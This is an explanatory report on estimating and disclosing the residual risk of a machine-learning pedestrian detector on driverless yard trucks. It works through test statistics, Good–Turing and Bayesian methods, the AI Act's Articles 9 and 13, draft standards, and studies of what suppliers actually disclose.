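Residual risk is the risk left after the supplier's measures. Each hazard has its own residual risk, and the overall residual risk includes all of them. For example, the supplier might accept up to 0.00002 injuries an hour from any one hazard and up to 0.00003 from the detector as a whole.

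| Hazard | Injuries per hour | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misses a person | 0.000019 | 0.00002 |
| Truck stops without need and a vehicle hits it from behind | 0.000008 | 0.00002 |
| Camera freezes on an old picture | 0.000006 | 0.00002 |
| All hazards | 0.000033 | 0.00003 |

Each hazard is within its own limit, but the combined risk is too high. In a fleet of 100 trucks that each run 2,000 hours a year, the hazards add up to 6.6 injuries a year, more than the 6 the supplier had decided to accept.

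Without a limit on the total, a supplier could get almost any risk accepted by splitting it into smaller ones. If the first row were split into four, for people in dark clothing, in rain capes, behind trailers and elsewhere, each row might show only 0.000005 injuries an hour, although the yard would be as dangerous as before.

Adding the figures makes sense only if they count injuries of similar severity and count each injury once. If the detector misses someone because the camera froze, the resulting injury belongs in one row or the other, not both. The sum also leaves out combinations of failures. If one faulty power supply can disable both the camera and the monitor, they will fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and that combination needs its own row. Some harms can't be added because they have no common unit. A recruitment system might slightly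 disadvantage older applicants and slightly increase the chance of a personal data leak, and we can't calculate whether the two together are too much.

### Accepted, uncertain and unidentified risk

Residual risk exists whether or not anyone has agreed to it. A risk is accepted when someone with the authority to do so decides to tolerate it. Before the supplier improved the monitor, the residual risk from missed people was about twice its limit, so it was not accepted. A supplier can also accept a risk without reducing it, for example by deciding that a rare scratch on a trailer needs no measure.

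Uncertainty concerns how well the supplier knows the figure. Two misses in 1,000 encounters and 200 misses in 100,000 both give a miss rate of 0.002, but the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.0002 to 0.007 in the smaller test and from 0.0017 to 0.0023 in the larger one. A supplier that enters "low" for both hides a large difference, because the true rate in the smaller test could be three times the estimate.

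An unidentified risk is one that nobody has put in the table, such as the one involving workers in reflective rain capes before testing revealed it. It is still part of the residual risk, because it remains after all the measures. A stated overall residual risk is therefore the total of only the identified risks, and the true total is higher by an unknown amount.

### What a clean test record supports

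If a system completes a test without a miss, its true miss rate is likely to be low, though probably not zero, and the length of the test limits how high it is likely to be. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

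The supplier therefore needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss to support a miss rate of 0.0001. At two encounters an hour, a single truck would need 15,000 hours, or seven and a half years at 2,000 hours a year. The same reasoning gives much larger numbers for cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) starts from the 2013 rate for American drivers of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car is no worse would take 275 million miles without a fatality.

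The 95 per cent means that a detector with a miss rate above the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing such a clean record. This figure is easily misread as the probability that the miss rate is below the bound.

A detector that only just meets the target will also usually fail the test. If its true miss rate is exactly 0.0001, it has a one in twenty chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. At a rate of 0.00001, the chance is about three in four. A single miss raises the requirement from 30,000 encounters to about 47,000, and strictly, the count starts again after retraining.

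All of this assumes that the encounters are independent. Suppose the 30,000 encounters involve 300 workers, each walking past the truck 100 times in the same clothes. If clothing largely determines whether the detector finds someone, the test is closer to 300 independent encounters than to 30,000, and the bound rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The true bound is somewhere between the two. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relax the assumption by giving the system a separate, unknown probability of failing when its previous run failed. That would help account for consecutive misses in one corner of the yard on one evening, but probably less for a worker whose dark overalls cause a miss every few days.

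### What failures in staged trials support

The supplier can't wait for encounters outside the domain to happen, so it stages them with dummies. If it stages 200 and the detector misses 20, the estimated miss rate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 6 to 15 per cent.

That interval covers only chance variation under the staged conditions. Suppose 160 of the trials took place at 15 lux, with 8 misses, and 40 took place at 10 lux, with 12. The miss rates are then 5 and 30 per cent, and the overall 10 per cent depends on the mix that the testers chose. If half of a yard's encounters outside the domain occur at 15 lux and half at 10 lux, the same rates give an overall miss rate of 17.5 per cent, above the top of the interval. The trials also provide no evidence about snow, because none took place in it.

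The share of misses that the monitor catches is even less certain, because the supplier can estimate it only from the 20 misses. If the improved monitor stopped the truck in time for 19 of them, there was one uncaught miss in 200 trials, a rate of 0.5 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for that rate runs from 0.01 to 2.8 per cent. Using that interval in the zone formula, with every other figure held fixed, turns the estimate of 0.000019 injuries an hour into a range from about 0.000015 to 0.000042. The top of the range is more than twice the supplier's limit.

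### The chance of meeting a new kind of condition

The intervals above concern conditions that the supplier has already encountered. Another method estimates how often it will encounter new ones. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this method while working on the German Enigma cipher. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) introduces the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws balls, puts each one back, and wants to know the probability that the next will be a new colour.

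The Good–Turing estimate is the number of colours seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws. If a draw picked at random from the record had been the last, it would have brought a new colour only if that colour appears nowhere else in the record. The share of such draws therefore estimates how often a draw brings a new colour.

In the yard, the supplier could record 2,000 encounters and ask someone to sort them by kind, such as a person walking in dry daylight, a person crouching in rain, or someone pushing a bicycle at dusk. If eight kinds occur exactly once, the estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is 8/2,000, or 0.4 per cent.

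This estimate could supply the zone formula's missing term for untested kinds of encounter. If the detector missed everyone in these new encounters, that would add 0.004 misses per encounter, about twenty times the total of 0.000194 in the supplier's analysis. A miss rate of 10 per cent would add 0.0004, about twice that total. The new kinds may be harmless, but with 2,000 observations the supplier can't rule out that the risks missing from its table are larger than those in it.

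The estimate assumes independent observations from a single, unchanging distribution. If the supplier recorded all 2,000 encounters in one yard in June, the estimate applies only to that yard in that month. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* notes that results of this type cover only the total probability of everything unseen, so the 0.4 per cent cannot be split into separate figures for snow and wheelchairs. The error can also be large. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that, for the least favourable distribution, no method can have an expected squared error below 0.25/n. With 2,000 observations, that is a typical error of about one percentage point, more than twice the estimate. The error is probably smaller when most encounters belong to a few common kinds.

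The choice of categories affects the estimate more than any of this. If the supplier sorts encounters only into "dry" and "wet", it will soon have seen each many times, and the estimate will be zero. If it also records posture, clothing, distance and the colour of the nearest trailer, nearly every encounter will be unique and the estimate will approach 100 per cent. The supplier needs categories that separate conditions in which the detector might behave differently, and choosing them takes the same imagination that the method was supposed to make less necessary. A person must also do the sorting, because a detector that mistakes a pedestrian in a rain cape for a trailer will not log a new kind of pedestrian.

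*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies the idea to machine learning and extends it from conditions never seen to those seen fewer than a chosen number of times. One of its datasets contains 1,533 short recordings of people wearing motion sensors. The recordings fall into 14 kinds when sorted by activity alone, 44 when the tilt of the sensor is added, and 78 when the intensity of movement is added too. With each refinement, a larger share of the recordings belongs to kinds with little data. The paper also finds that about 95 per cent of the probability lies in kinds seen fewer than five times, both for another set of motion recordings with even finer categories and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

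They read the match as a general property of deployed systems. This seems too strong, because the percentage depends heavily on how finely they divided the motion data. Their published figures also use observed frequencies instead of the Good–Turing estimate. Observed frequencies assign zero probability to any kind of condition that nobody has seen, so the calculation leaves out the conditions that Good and Turing wanted to count. The work is more useful for finding which kinds of condition need more data.

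### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Unlike the 3/n bound, Bayesian inference takes into account what the supplier knew before the test. The supplier states how probable it considers each possible miss rate, then updates those probabilities with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and when a test has no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on them.

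Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only a lowest conceivable failure rate and a confidence θ that the system has met an engineering goal ε. Many different sets of starting probabilities fit those statements. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim that the failure rate is at most p. After n trials without failure, that worst case puts all the favourable belief exactly at the goal and all the doubt just above p, where clean trials have the most difficulty exposing a bad system. The resulting confidence is

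θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If the yard detector has a goal of 0.00001 and a claim of 0.0001, the number of clean encounters needed for 95 per cent confidence depends on the starting confidence.

| Confidence before testing that the goal is met | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 10% | about 57,100 |

The pattern is the same for cars. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues' calculation requires 69 million if the assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the car meets a goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor starts out 10 per cent confident. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about anything better.

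They also consider a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in city A and then moves to city B. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe in B, it needs about 19 million further clean miles there. At 80 per cent confidence it needs 170 million, more than it needed in A, because the assessor has no direct belief that the car meets its goal in B. A supplier with excellent results from dry yards would be in a similar position when selling to a snowy yard.

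Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting confidence on simulation, the record of similar systems, and verification of simple safety components that do not use machine learning. A light sensor wired to the brakes could justify high starting confidence, but a learned detector in conditions it was never designed for could not. The method therefore helps least where the supplier has the least test data.

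Poor records can also undermine an estimate of residual risk. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, and that fails once after a long run without failures. An assessor who learns only that it failed can regain 95 per cent confidence after enough further decisions without failure. On otherwise identical assumptions, an assessor who also learns whether the failure was a needless intervention or an overlooked danger may never regain it. This is because the assumptions allow for a reliable monitor that practically never makes that particular error, so the error counts as overwhelming evidence that this monitor is unreliable. Confidence can recover only if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure.

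The vaguer log therefore gives the more favourable result, which Salako and Muhammad call "dangerously optimistic". The yard truck's log would have this defect if it recorded "wrong decision" without separating needless stops from missed people. Salako and Muhammad also restrict each claim to one narrow set of conditions, such as a dry city junction in daylight at 10 to 15 metres a second with a particular software version. They describe independence between successive decisions as "only approximate, at best".

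### Whether risk outside the domain has an honest number

These methods need either observations or well-founded beliefs, and outside the domain the supplier has few of either. A sceptic could argue that it should publish no figure at all for the risk there:

1. Such a figure requires the frequency of conditions outside the domain, the miss rate in those conditions and the harm per miss.
2. Trials sample only conditions that somebody imagined and could stage, so the miss rate elsewhere is unknown.
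3. The frequency depends on the customer's lamps, shifts and weather, which the supplier neither controls nor fully knows.
4. Failures there are not independent, because every truck runs the same software and one dark evening affects all the trucks in a yard. The number of trials therefore overstates the evidence.
5. A product with an unknown factor is a guess, and printing it as 0.000019 makes it look like a measurement.

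The premise about the customer is the easiest to answer. The supplier can state a miss rate for 10 to 15 lux, and each customer can multiply it by its own number of encounters in such light. The result is an estimate for each yard rather than a single figure for the product.

Failures are not independent of one another, but this does not change the expected number of injuries if the trials represent the conditions in service. It makes the estimate less certain and the injuries more clustered. The supplier can allow for the dependence by counting evenings or yards instead of encounters, which widens the interval.

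The premise about imagination is much harder to answer. Good–Turing estimation gives some idea of how often new conditions occur, but not of how the detector behaves in them. More trials of the imagined conditions do not help either, because a supplier could narrow the interval for darkness to a tenth of a percentage point without learning anything about how the detector behaves in snow.

This rules out a single figure for everything outside the domain, but some useful bounds can be calculated without knowing how well the detector works there. Suppose the detector misses everyone outside the domain, the monitor never works, and 5 per cent of misses injure someone, as they do inside it. If 1 per cent of encounters happen outside the domain, that gives 0.001 injuries an hour, or one in 1,000 hours. This is 50 times the supplier's limit, so the supplier needs evidence about the detector and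 the monitor. It would not need that evidence if a switch cut the trucks' power whenever the yard lamps failed and only one encounter in 10,000 then took place outside the domain. The worst case would be 0.00001 injuries an hour, which is half the limit.

A range can also be enough to make a decision, even when the risk remains uncertain. The supplier could choose to improve the monitor without knowing the exact miss rate outside the domain, because at any rate between 6 and 15 per cent, the planned improvement reduces misses by more than either retraining or brighter lamps would.

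When a risk can't be estimated even as a range, it may still be possible to rank the scenarios. If the lamps in a yard fail several times a year while people are on foot, and snow falls there once in ten years, lamp failures should rank first unless the detector is dozens of times worse in snow. A ranking leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of, and readers may mistake the top of the list for the worst that can happen.

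No trial can support a single precise figure for overall residual risk that includes conditions outside the operational domain. It would be more accurate to give the total for tested conditions, with its uncertainty interval, and to list the other conditions separately with whatever bound or ranking is available.

### What Article 9(5) requires

The AI Act requires a judgement about whether residual risk is acceptable, even when the evidence is this incomplete. Under Article 9(5), a supplier's measures must be such that "the relevant residual risk associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk are both "judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*, consolidated version of July 2026). The supplier must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", control those it cannot eliminate, and give customers the information that Article 13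 requires.

The duty to identify risks covers only those that are known or reasonably foreseeable, so a supplier that misses a risk breaches the law only if it should have foreseen it. Article 9(3) restricts the whole article to risks that the supplier can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Article 9(8) requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, which should stop a supplier from measuring a miss rate of 2 per cent and then declaring 3 per cent acceptable. None of these provisions sets a numerical limit or explains how to judge what is acceptable.

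### As far as feasible or as far as reasonable

Lawyers disagree about how far suppliers must reduce risk. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required them to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue that this was unworkable, because a supplier can always add one more measure and the wording sets no limit.

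Their main evidence comes from medical devices, where European law already used the phrase. The standard ISO 14971 had treated it as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows cost to be considered. The Commission objected in 2010, and a later European edition of the standard excluded economic considerations. The group representing device certifiers then reported uncertainty about where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep weighing costs but put the calculation in a separate document. If many manufacturers followed that advice, the strict rule made decisions less transparent while cost influenced them as much as before.

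In practice, manufacturers reduced risk only as far as the "state of the art", a standard that Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider so vague that it is almost circular. If it means good industry practice, the industry sets its own limit. They would prefer a reasonableness test like the one in negligence law, which weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and its effect on the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would save lives, but no country imposes one on all its roads because it would make driving much less useful.

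They also set out the case against their own view. A reasonableness standard requires engineers to decide how much a safety measure or a fundamental right is worth, often before anyone has used the system, and their employer saves money if they set that value low. A strict rule at least makes it clear that cost is no excuse. To counter this, they want the test to favour safety. Under "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a supplier may omit a measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. They also want regulators and affected groups to have a say in what counts as acceptable.

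The choice of test can change which safety measures are required, as an invented example shows. A second camera would cost the yard fleet 200,000 euros a year and prevent two injuries a year, valued at 60,000 euros each. A radar system would cost 3 million euros a year and prevent one injury every two years. In this example, "grossly disproportionate" means a cost more than three times the benefit, although the principle itself sets no multiple.

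| Test | Second camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Costs must not exceed benefits | Not required | Not required |
| ALARP | Required | Not required |
| As far as technically feasible, read literally | Required | Required |

The final wording of the Act is a compromise. The European Parliament had proposed the phrases "as far as technically feasible" and "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The Act includes the first but drops "reasonably" from the second, although Article 9(3) uses that word to limit which risks the article covers.

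Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the result as ALARP, meaning that a supplier must keep reducing risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. This reading would make the article workable, and it fits the Act's other references to proportion and balance. But Article 9(5) mentions neither cost nor disproportion, and a court could read "technically feasible" literally and require the radar. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a supplier is safer documenting its reasons, including cost, for rejecting each feasible measure.

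Teichmann also points out that the standard for acceptable risk changes over time. If a new training method halves the miss rate in the dark and competitors adopt it, a residual risk that was acceptable last year may no longer be, even though the detector and the yard are the same.

### Criteria without levels

The draft CEN-CENELEC standard, prEN 18228, requires suppliers to set criteria for acceptable risk but leaves the numerical levels to them. Separate clauses cover the criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk. Suppliers are also expected to take account of the state of the art, which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research.

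One good reason to leave out the levels is that the draft has to cover trucks, medical software and recruitment systems, and a limit in injuries per hour can't be applied to a program that sorts job applications. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also doubt that standards bodies, whose members come largely from industry, have the legitimacy to decide how much risk to fundamental rights society should bear. But the draft leaves that decision to the supplier, which has even less legitimacy and a direct interest in the answer. Two suppliers with identical detectors could both follow the draft, and one could set its limit at 0.00002 injuries an hour and reject its product while the other set its limit at 0.00005 and sold it.

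A criterion also has to specify which figure must meet it. The estimate for missed people, 0.000019 injuries an hour, is below the supplier's limit, but the top of the range, 0.000042, is not. Article 9(5) does not settle which counts. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want suppliers to resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution, which suggests using the upper figure. Because the estimate is so close to the limit, the supplier would need over 50,000 staged trials in the dark to bring the upper figure below it, even if its other figures were exact. It would do better to improve the monitor again or keep people away from the trucks when the lamps fail.

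## What the customer should be told, and what suppliers disclose

Only the yard's operator can keep people away from the trucks when the lamps fail, and it will do so only if the supplier explains that this is necessary. The operator also needs to know where the detector is meant to work and how often it will still miss someone when everybody follows the rules. Manuals often fail to separate these three messages, sometimes putting them all in a single sentence.

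### Limits, instructions and remaining risk

For the yard detector, the messages might read as follows:

- **Limit:** "We designed the detector for light above 20 lux at ground level and rain below 10 millimetres an hour."
- **Instruction:** "If a lamp fails, stop the trucks in that part of the yard until the light is back above 20 lux."
- **Disclosure:** "In light between 20 and 40 lux, the detector misses about one person in 1,000."

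An operator that is told only the limit has to work out what to do about a failed lamp. If it is given only the instruction, it may believe that the trucks are harmless as long as the lamps work.

ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, separates instructions from disclosure of residual risk. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, a white paper from the British standards body BSI, calls instructions "information for safety" and classes them as a way of controlling risk. They include warnings against reusing single-use devices and schedules for calibrating instruments. Disclosure only describes the risk that remains. A clinic may learn that radiation therapy can redden the skin or that breaking up kidney stones can leave blood in the urine. Following the instructions more carefully will not prevent either effect, but the clinic can decide whether the treatment suits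 a particular patient or whether another device would be better.

A supplier can tell the two apart by asking what risk would remain if the customer followed the manual completely. "Clean the lens every eight hours" is an instruction, because the risk from a dirty lens largely disappears when the operator complies. "Through a clean lens in good light, the detector misses one person in 10,000" is a disclosure. "Take care at dusk" is neither, because it doesn't specify a definite action or the size of the risk.

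The supplier also has to disclose the risk outside the domain. Even a conscientious operator needs a few minutes to notice a dead lamp, and people may be walking in the dark meanwhile. With the retrained model and the better monitor, the supplier expects about a quarter of all remaining misses to occur outside the domain, and disclosing only the risk inside it would leave them out.

### Article 13 of the AI Act

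The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to provide instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* (consolidated text of July 2026) lists the minimum contents, most of which have an obvious counterpart in the yard.

| Article 13 requires | For the yard detector |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Stopping driverless trucks for people on foot |
| Expected accuracy, and circumstances that may affect it | Miss rates, and how darkness and rain change them |
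| Circumstances that may lead to risks, including under foreseeable misuse | A failed lamp; a manager who tapes over the light sensor |
| Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" | The miss rate for people in reflective rain capes |
| Human oversight, maintenance and expected lifetime | Who can stop a truck; how often to clean the lens |
| How to collect and interpret logs, where relevant | A record of the minutes spent below 20 lux |

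Article 13 covers limits, instructions and descriptions of risk, but the phrase "residual risk" appears instead in Article 9(5), which lists the information under Article 13 among the measures for managing risk. The Act therefore treats everything in the instructions as a way of controlling risk, even facts the customer cannot act on.

Article 13 requires suppliers to state the expected level of accuracy and to give information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear". It does not explicitly require a probability of harm, a statistical range or a list of untested conditions. But if a supplier has measured a 5 per cent miss rate at 15 lux, a warning that "poor light may affect detection" seems incomplete without that figure. The supplier might argue that the warning is enough because it names a circumstance that can lead to risk. No court has yet confirmed the stricter reading, because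 the article does not yet apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives it the same starting dates as Article 9.

### Draft standards for customer information

The draft standard prEN 18229-1 was going to fill in the details of Article 13. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) still described it as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards committee has since divided it, and the May 2026 draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* covers only logging. Its short clause on instructions for use presumably concerns logs, given the draft's scope. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists transparency as part 2 and human oversight as part 3, both still under development in July. The human-oversight draft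 was open for comment in Germany until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

The split has left an outdated reference in CEN-CENELEC's risk-management draft, prEN 18228, which also dates from May. The draft still lists part 1 under its old title among the documents it relies on. A supplier that followed the reference to find out what to tell customers would find a standard about logs. The committee will probably correct this before publication.

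However, logs do help the customer. The logging draft includes events that help deployers monitor operation. A monthly count of minutes below 20 lux would show the yard's operator how often its trucks leave their domain. A manual can't include that figure because it depends on the yard.

Machinery makers have a separate standard for instruction handbooks, ISO 20607, which is under revision. The scope published by DIN includes information on residual risks but excludes logic with "partially or fully self-evolving behaviour including machine learning". A detector that stops learning before delivery may or may not count as self-evolving. Until that is clear, the truck maker can't rely on the standard for instructions about the detector, which is the part of the truck that most needs explaining.

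### LNE's product sheet

Under the LNE scheme, the customer gets information before purchase. Delaborde describes a product sheet intended to let buyers make an informed choice. It covers the intended use, the operating domain and its limitations, performance, integration, maintenance, how supplier and customer will communicate, and the risk analysis. If an operator learns about the 20-lux limit only from the manual delivered with its trucks, it has already paid for them and may not have budgeted for lamps.

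Under the scheme, developers should also document "contraindications" and "non-indications". Delaborde's slides do not define these terms, but in medicine a contraindication is a reason not to use a treatment because it could do harm, and a non-indication is a use the treatment was not intended for. Light of 10 lux would be a contraindication for the trucks, because the supplier has seen the detector miss 30 per cent of people at that level. Counting pallets with the detector would be a non-indication. Customers can then distinguish limits based on evidence of danger from those based only on a lack of evidence, which they could not do if both were listed as "limitations".

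The product sheet puts the risk analysis last, as a heading with nothing under it. The standard requires suppliers to report residual risks and behaviour outside the domain, but according to Hussain and colleagues' summary, it doesn't set a format or require a rate. A certified supplier could apparently comply with either a page of figures or a few sentences.

### Application conditions on railways

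Railway customers have to respond to the safety conditions that suppliers disclose. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, requires the supplier's safety case to list "safety-related application conditions", the rules and constraints that must hold for the supplier's safety claims to be valid. Whoever builds the product into a larger system must show that the larger system meets each condition, or pass the condition on to the next organisation in the chain. The operator receives any conditions that remain and must show that it meets them in service.

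The yard has a similar chain, from the detector's supplier to the truck maker to the logistics firm.

| Condition set by the detector's supplier | Truck maker's response | Evidence from the yard operator |
|---|---|---|
| No faster than 10 kilometres an hour near the docks | Meets it with a speed limiter | None needed |
| A clean lens at least every eight hours | Passes it on | Cleaning log |
| At least 20 lux at ground level wherever people walk | Passes it on | Light survey, repeated every winter |
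| Nobody in a reflective rain cape | Passes it on | The operator cannot stop visitors from wearing them |

The last row shows the advantage of requiring an answer. The instruction "do not wear reflective capes near the trucks" could stay in a manual for years without anyone checking whether it was realistic. Under the railway procedure, it becomes a condition that someone has to resolve before the trucks go into service, perhaps by retraining the detector or lending visitors ordinary vests.

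Application conditions are instructions, so an operator who has the full list and meets every condition still does not know how much risk is left. Railways use rates for this. According to Hussain and colleagues, EN 50129 gives each safety integrity level a range of tolerable hazard rates, and the range for the lowest level is from one in a million to one in 100,000 an hour. With two encounters an hour, the improved yard detector leaves about 0.0004 uncaught misses an hour, about 40 times the top of that range. The comparison is rough, because a slow truck differs from a train and most people the detector misses step aside. A customer can make it only if the supplier states a rate per hour.

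### Medical labelling and health software

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to disclose *significant* residual risks and lets them judge which are significant. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* explains that the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to tell users about *any* residual risks, so a company that follows only the standard may disclose too little to sell in Europe.

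In the United States, federal labelling rules for prescription devices (21 CFR 801.109) require information on relevant hazards, contraindications, side effects and precautions, but they prescribe no format for error rates. In January 2025 the regulator, the FDA, published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that recommends more detail, including performance in subgroups and known limitations. It suggests that one way to present this information is a model card, which is a short structured summary of a model. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

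A separate US rule came closer to requiring disclosure about use outside the domain. From the start of 2025, the health department's 2024 HTI-1 rule required developers of certified health-record software to give users a set of facts about any predictive model they supplied with it. One group of facts, headed "cautioned out-of-scope use", covers the tasks, situations and populations for which the developer advises against using the model, along with its known risks and limitations. For a model that predicts sepsis in adults, the entry might warn against using it on children. Doctors could open this information in the software itself.

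In December 2025 the department proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would drop these model-card requirements, so the future of the out-of-scope field depends on the final rule. The case for dropping the requirements is that filling in the fields costs developers money and doctors may rarely open them. These are better reasons to improve how the software presents the information than to stop collecting it, because a hospital's safety staff can use an entry that no doctor reads.

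### A residual-risk statement for the yard detector

Many manuals contain a sentence like "performance may degrade in poor weather". This is true of nearly every camera, and no test result could contradict it. The yard's operator can't tell from it whether to buy brighter lamps, stop work in drizzle or do nothing. An entry for darkness could look like this instead, again with invented figures.

| Field | Entry |
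|---|---|
| Condition | Light below 20 lux on a dry night, for example after a lamp failure |
| Observed behaviour | The detector does not report a person in the truck's path; the truck drives on unless the monitor stops it |
| Test basis | 200 staged encounters with dummies in two yards, current model and monitor |
| Rate, with 95 per cent range | At 15 lux, 8 of 160 missed: 5 per cent (2 to 10). At 10 lux, 12 of 40 missed: 30 per cent (17 to 47). The monitor stopped the truck in time for 19 of these 20 |
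| Warning sign | None from the detector. Look for failed lamps, and measure the light behind parked trailers |
| Customer action | Stop the trucks and keep people out until the light is above 20 lux |
| Not tested | Below 10 lux; darkness combined with rain, fog or snow; moving people; wheelchairs |

The entry gives counts as well as percentages so that a safety engineer can see how little evidence there is for the monitor, which was tested on only 20 misses.

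The warning-sign field may be the most useful line for daily work, because operators learn from it that the detector gives no sign when it misses something. Without that line, staff might reasonably assume that the truck would then flash a light or stop.

For a yard in northern Norway, the list of untested conditions, which only the supplier can provide, could matter more than any of the rates. A customer who reads a long table of results with no entry for snow may conclude that snow caused no problems, when nobody tested the system in snow.

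A second entry would cover the risk that remains inside the limits, when the light is 20 to 40 lux or rain falls at 5 to 10 millimetres an hour. If the detector missed 4 people in 4,000 staged encounters, the rate is 0.1 per cent, with a range from 0.03 to 0.26. An operator can apply this rate to its own yard. If it has ten trucks, each with 4,000 encounters a year, and 5 per cent of those encounters happen in these conditions, it should expect about two missed people a year in them and, if one miss in twenty injures someone, one injury in ten years. In the customer-action field, the supplier can't promise to remove the risk. It could suggest separate walkways, and otherwise leave the operator to decide whether the trucks are worth the risk.

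The statement needs separate entries for unneeded stops and frozen camera pictures, and it should end with the total for all hazards. In the earlier example, that total exceeded the supplier's limit, so the supplier would have to reduce it before issuing the statement.

### One version for the engineer and one for the driver

The operator's safety engineer has to decide whether to buy the trucks, where to put lamps and which shifts to allow. This reader needs the whole table, along with the software versions and someone to call about it. A lorry driver who has just parked at dock 14 and wants a coffee needs to know where to walk. For the driver, the supplier might draft a sign:

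> Driverless trucks may not see you, even in good light. Stay on the marked path. If the lamps are out, do not enter. Call the gate.

The sign consists mostly of instructions, but its first sentence is a disclosure. It includes the words "even in good light" because nearly half of the misses that remain after the supplier's improvements happen in the core of the domain, since most encounters happen there. A sign that warned only about darkness would encourage people to trust the trucks in good light, despite these misses.

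The sign leaves out the rates to save space and because a driver who crosses the yard twice a week may take one miss in 10,000 encounters to mean that looking up is unnecessary. But to the engineer at a firm with 100 trucks and 400,000 encounters a year, the overall rate of 0.000194 means about 78 missed people a year.

The AI Act supports this kind of tailoring. Under Article 9(5) of the European Commission's consolidated text, suppliers must consider the knowledge, experience, education and training to be expected of the deployer. That covers the logistics firm but not the visiting driver, who is not a deployer and has never seen the contract. CEN-CENELEC's risk-management draft is broader. It defines "accompanying documentation" to include quick reference guides as well as manuals, and allows for sounds, images and tactile materials. A beacon that flashes when the light drops below 20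 lux could therefore count as documentation, and it would also reach drivers who can't read the sign.

Both versions should come from the same entry in the risk analysis. If the supplier finds that scratched lenses raise the minimum light level to 30 lux, it has to change the engineer's table, the beacon's setting and possibly the operator's definition of a failed lamp. The sign is easy to forget because it hangs on someone else's fence.

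### What suppliers disclose in practice

The best evidence comes from medical devices, because the FDA publishes a summary of the basis for most of its decisions. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. About 47 per cent of the summaries did not report the study design, 53 per cent did not report the training sample size, and 96 per cent gave no demographic information. Only 6 per cent mentioned risks to health.

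*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 devices on a 17-point scale for what their summaries reported about the data, the model and its performance. The average was 3.3. Devices reviewed after the FDA issued principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021 scored 0.88 points higher, so the principles may have helped, but only slightly.

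Both studies assessed public summaries, not the instructions supplied with the device. Hospitals may receive more information, and a low score does not prove that a manufacturer failed to analyse its risks. But a hospital comparing scanners before asking for quotations will often have little other information.

Model cards on public platforms show a similar gap. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 74 per cent of the cards had a section on training, but only 17 per cent had one on limitations and 15 per cent one on evaluation. Many of the developers were hobbyists or researchers with no customers, so the figures don't show what a commercial supplier would do. They do suggest that people find it easier to describe how they made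 a model than how it fails, perhaps because they already know how they made it but would have to run tests to find its failures.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, checks large developers against 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, perhaps partly because the index changed its indicators and added companies that disclose little. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, but IBM scored 95, so commercial pressure does not by itself make disclosure impossible.

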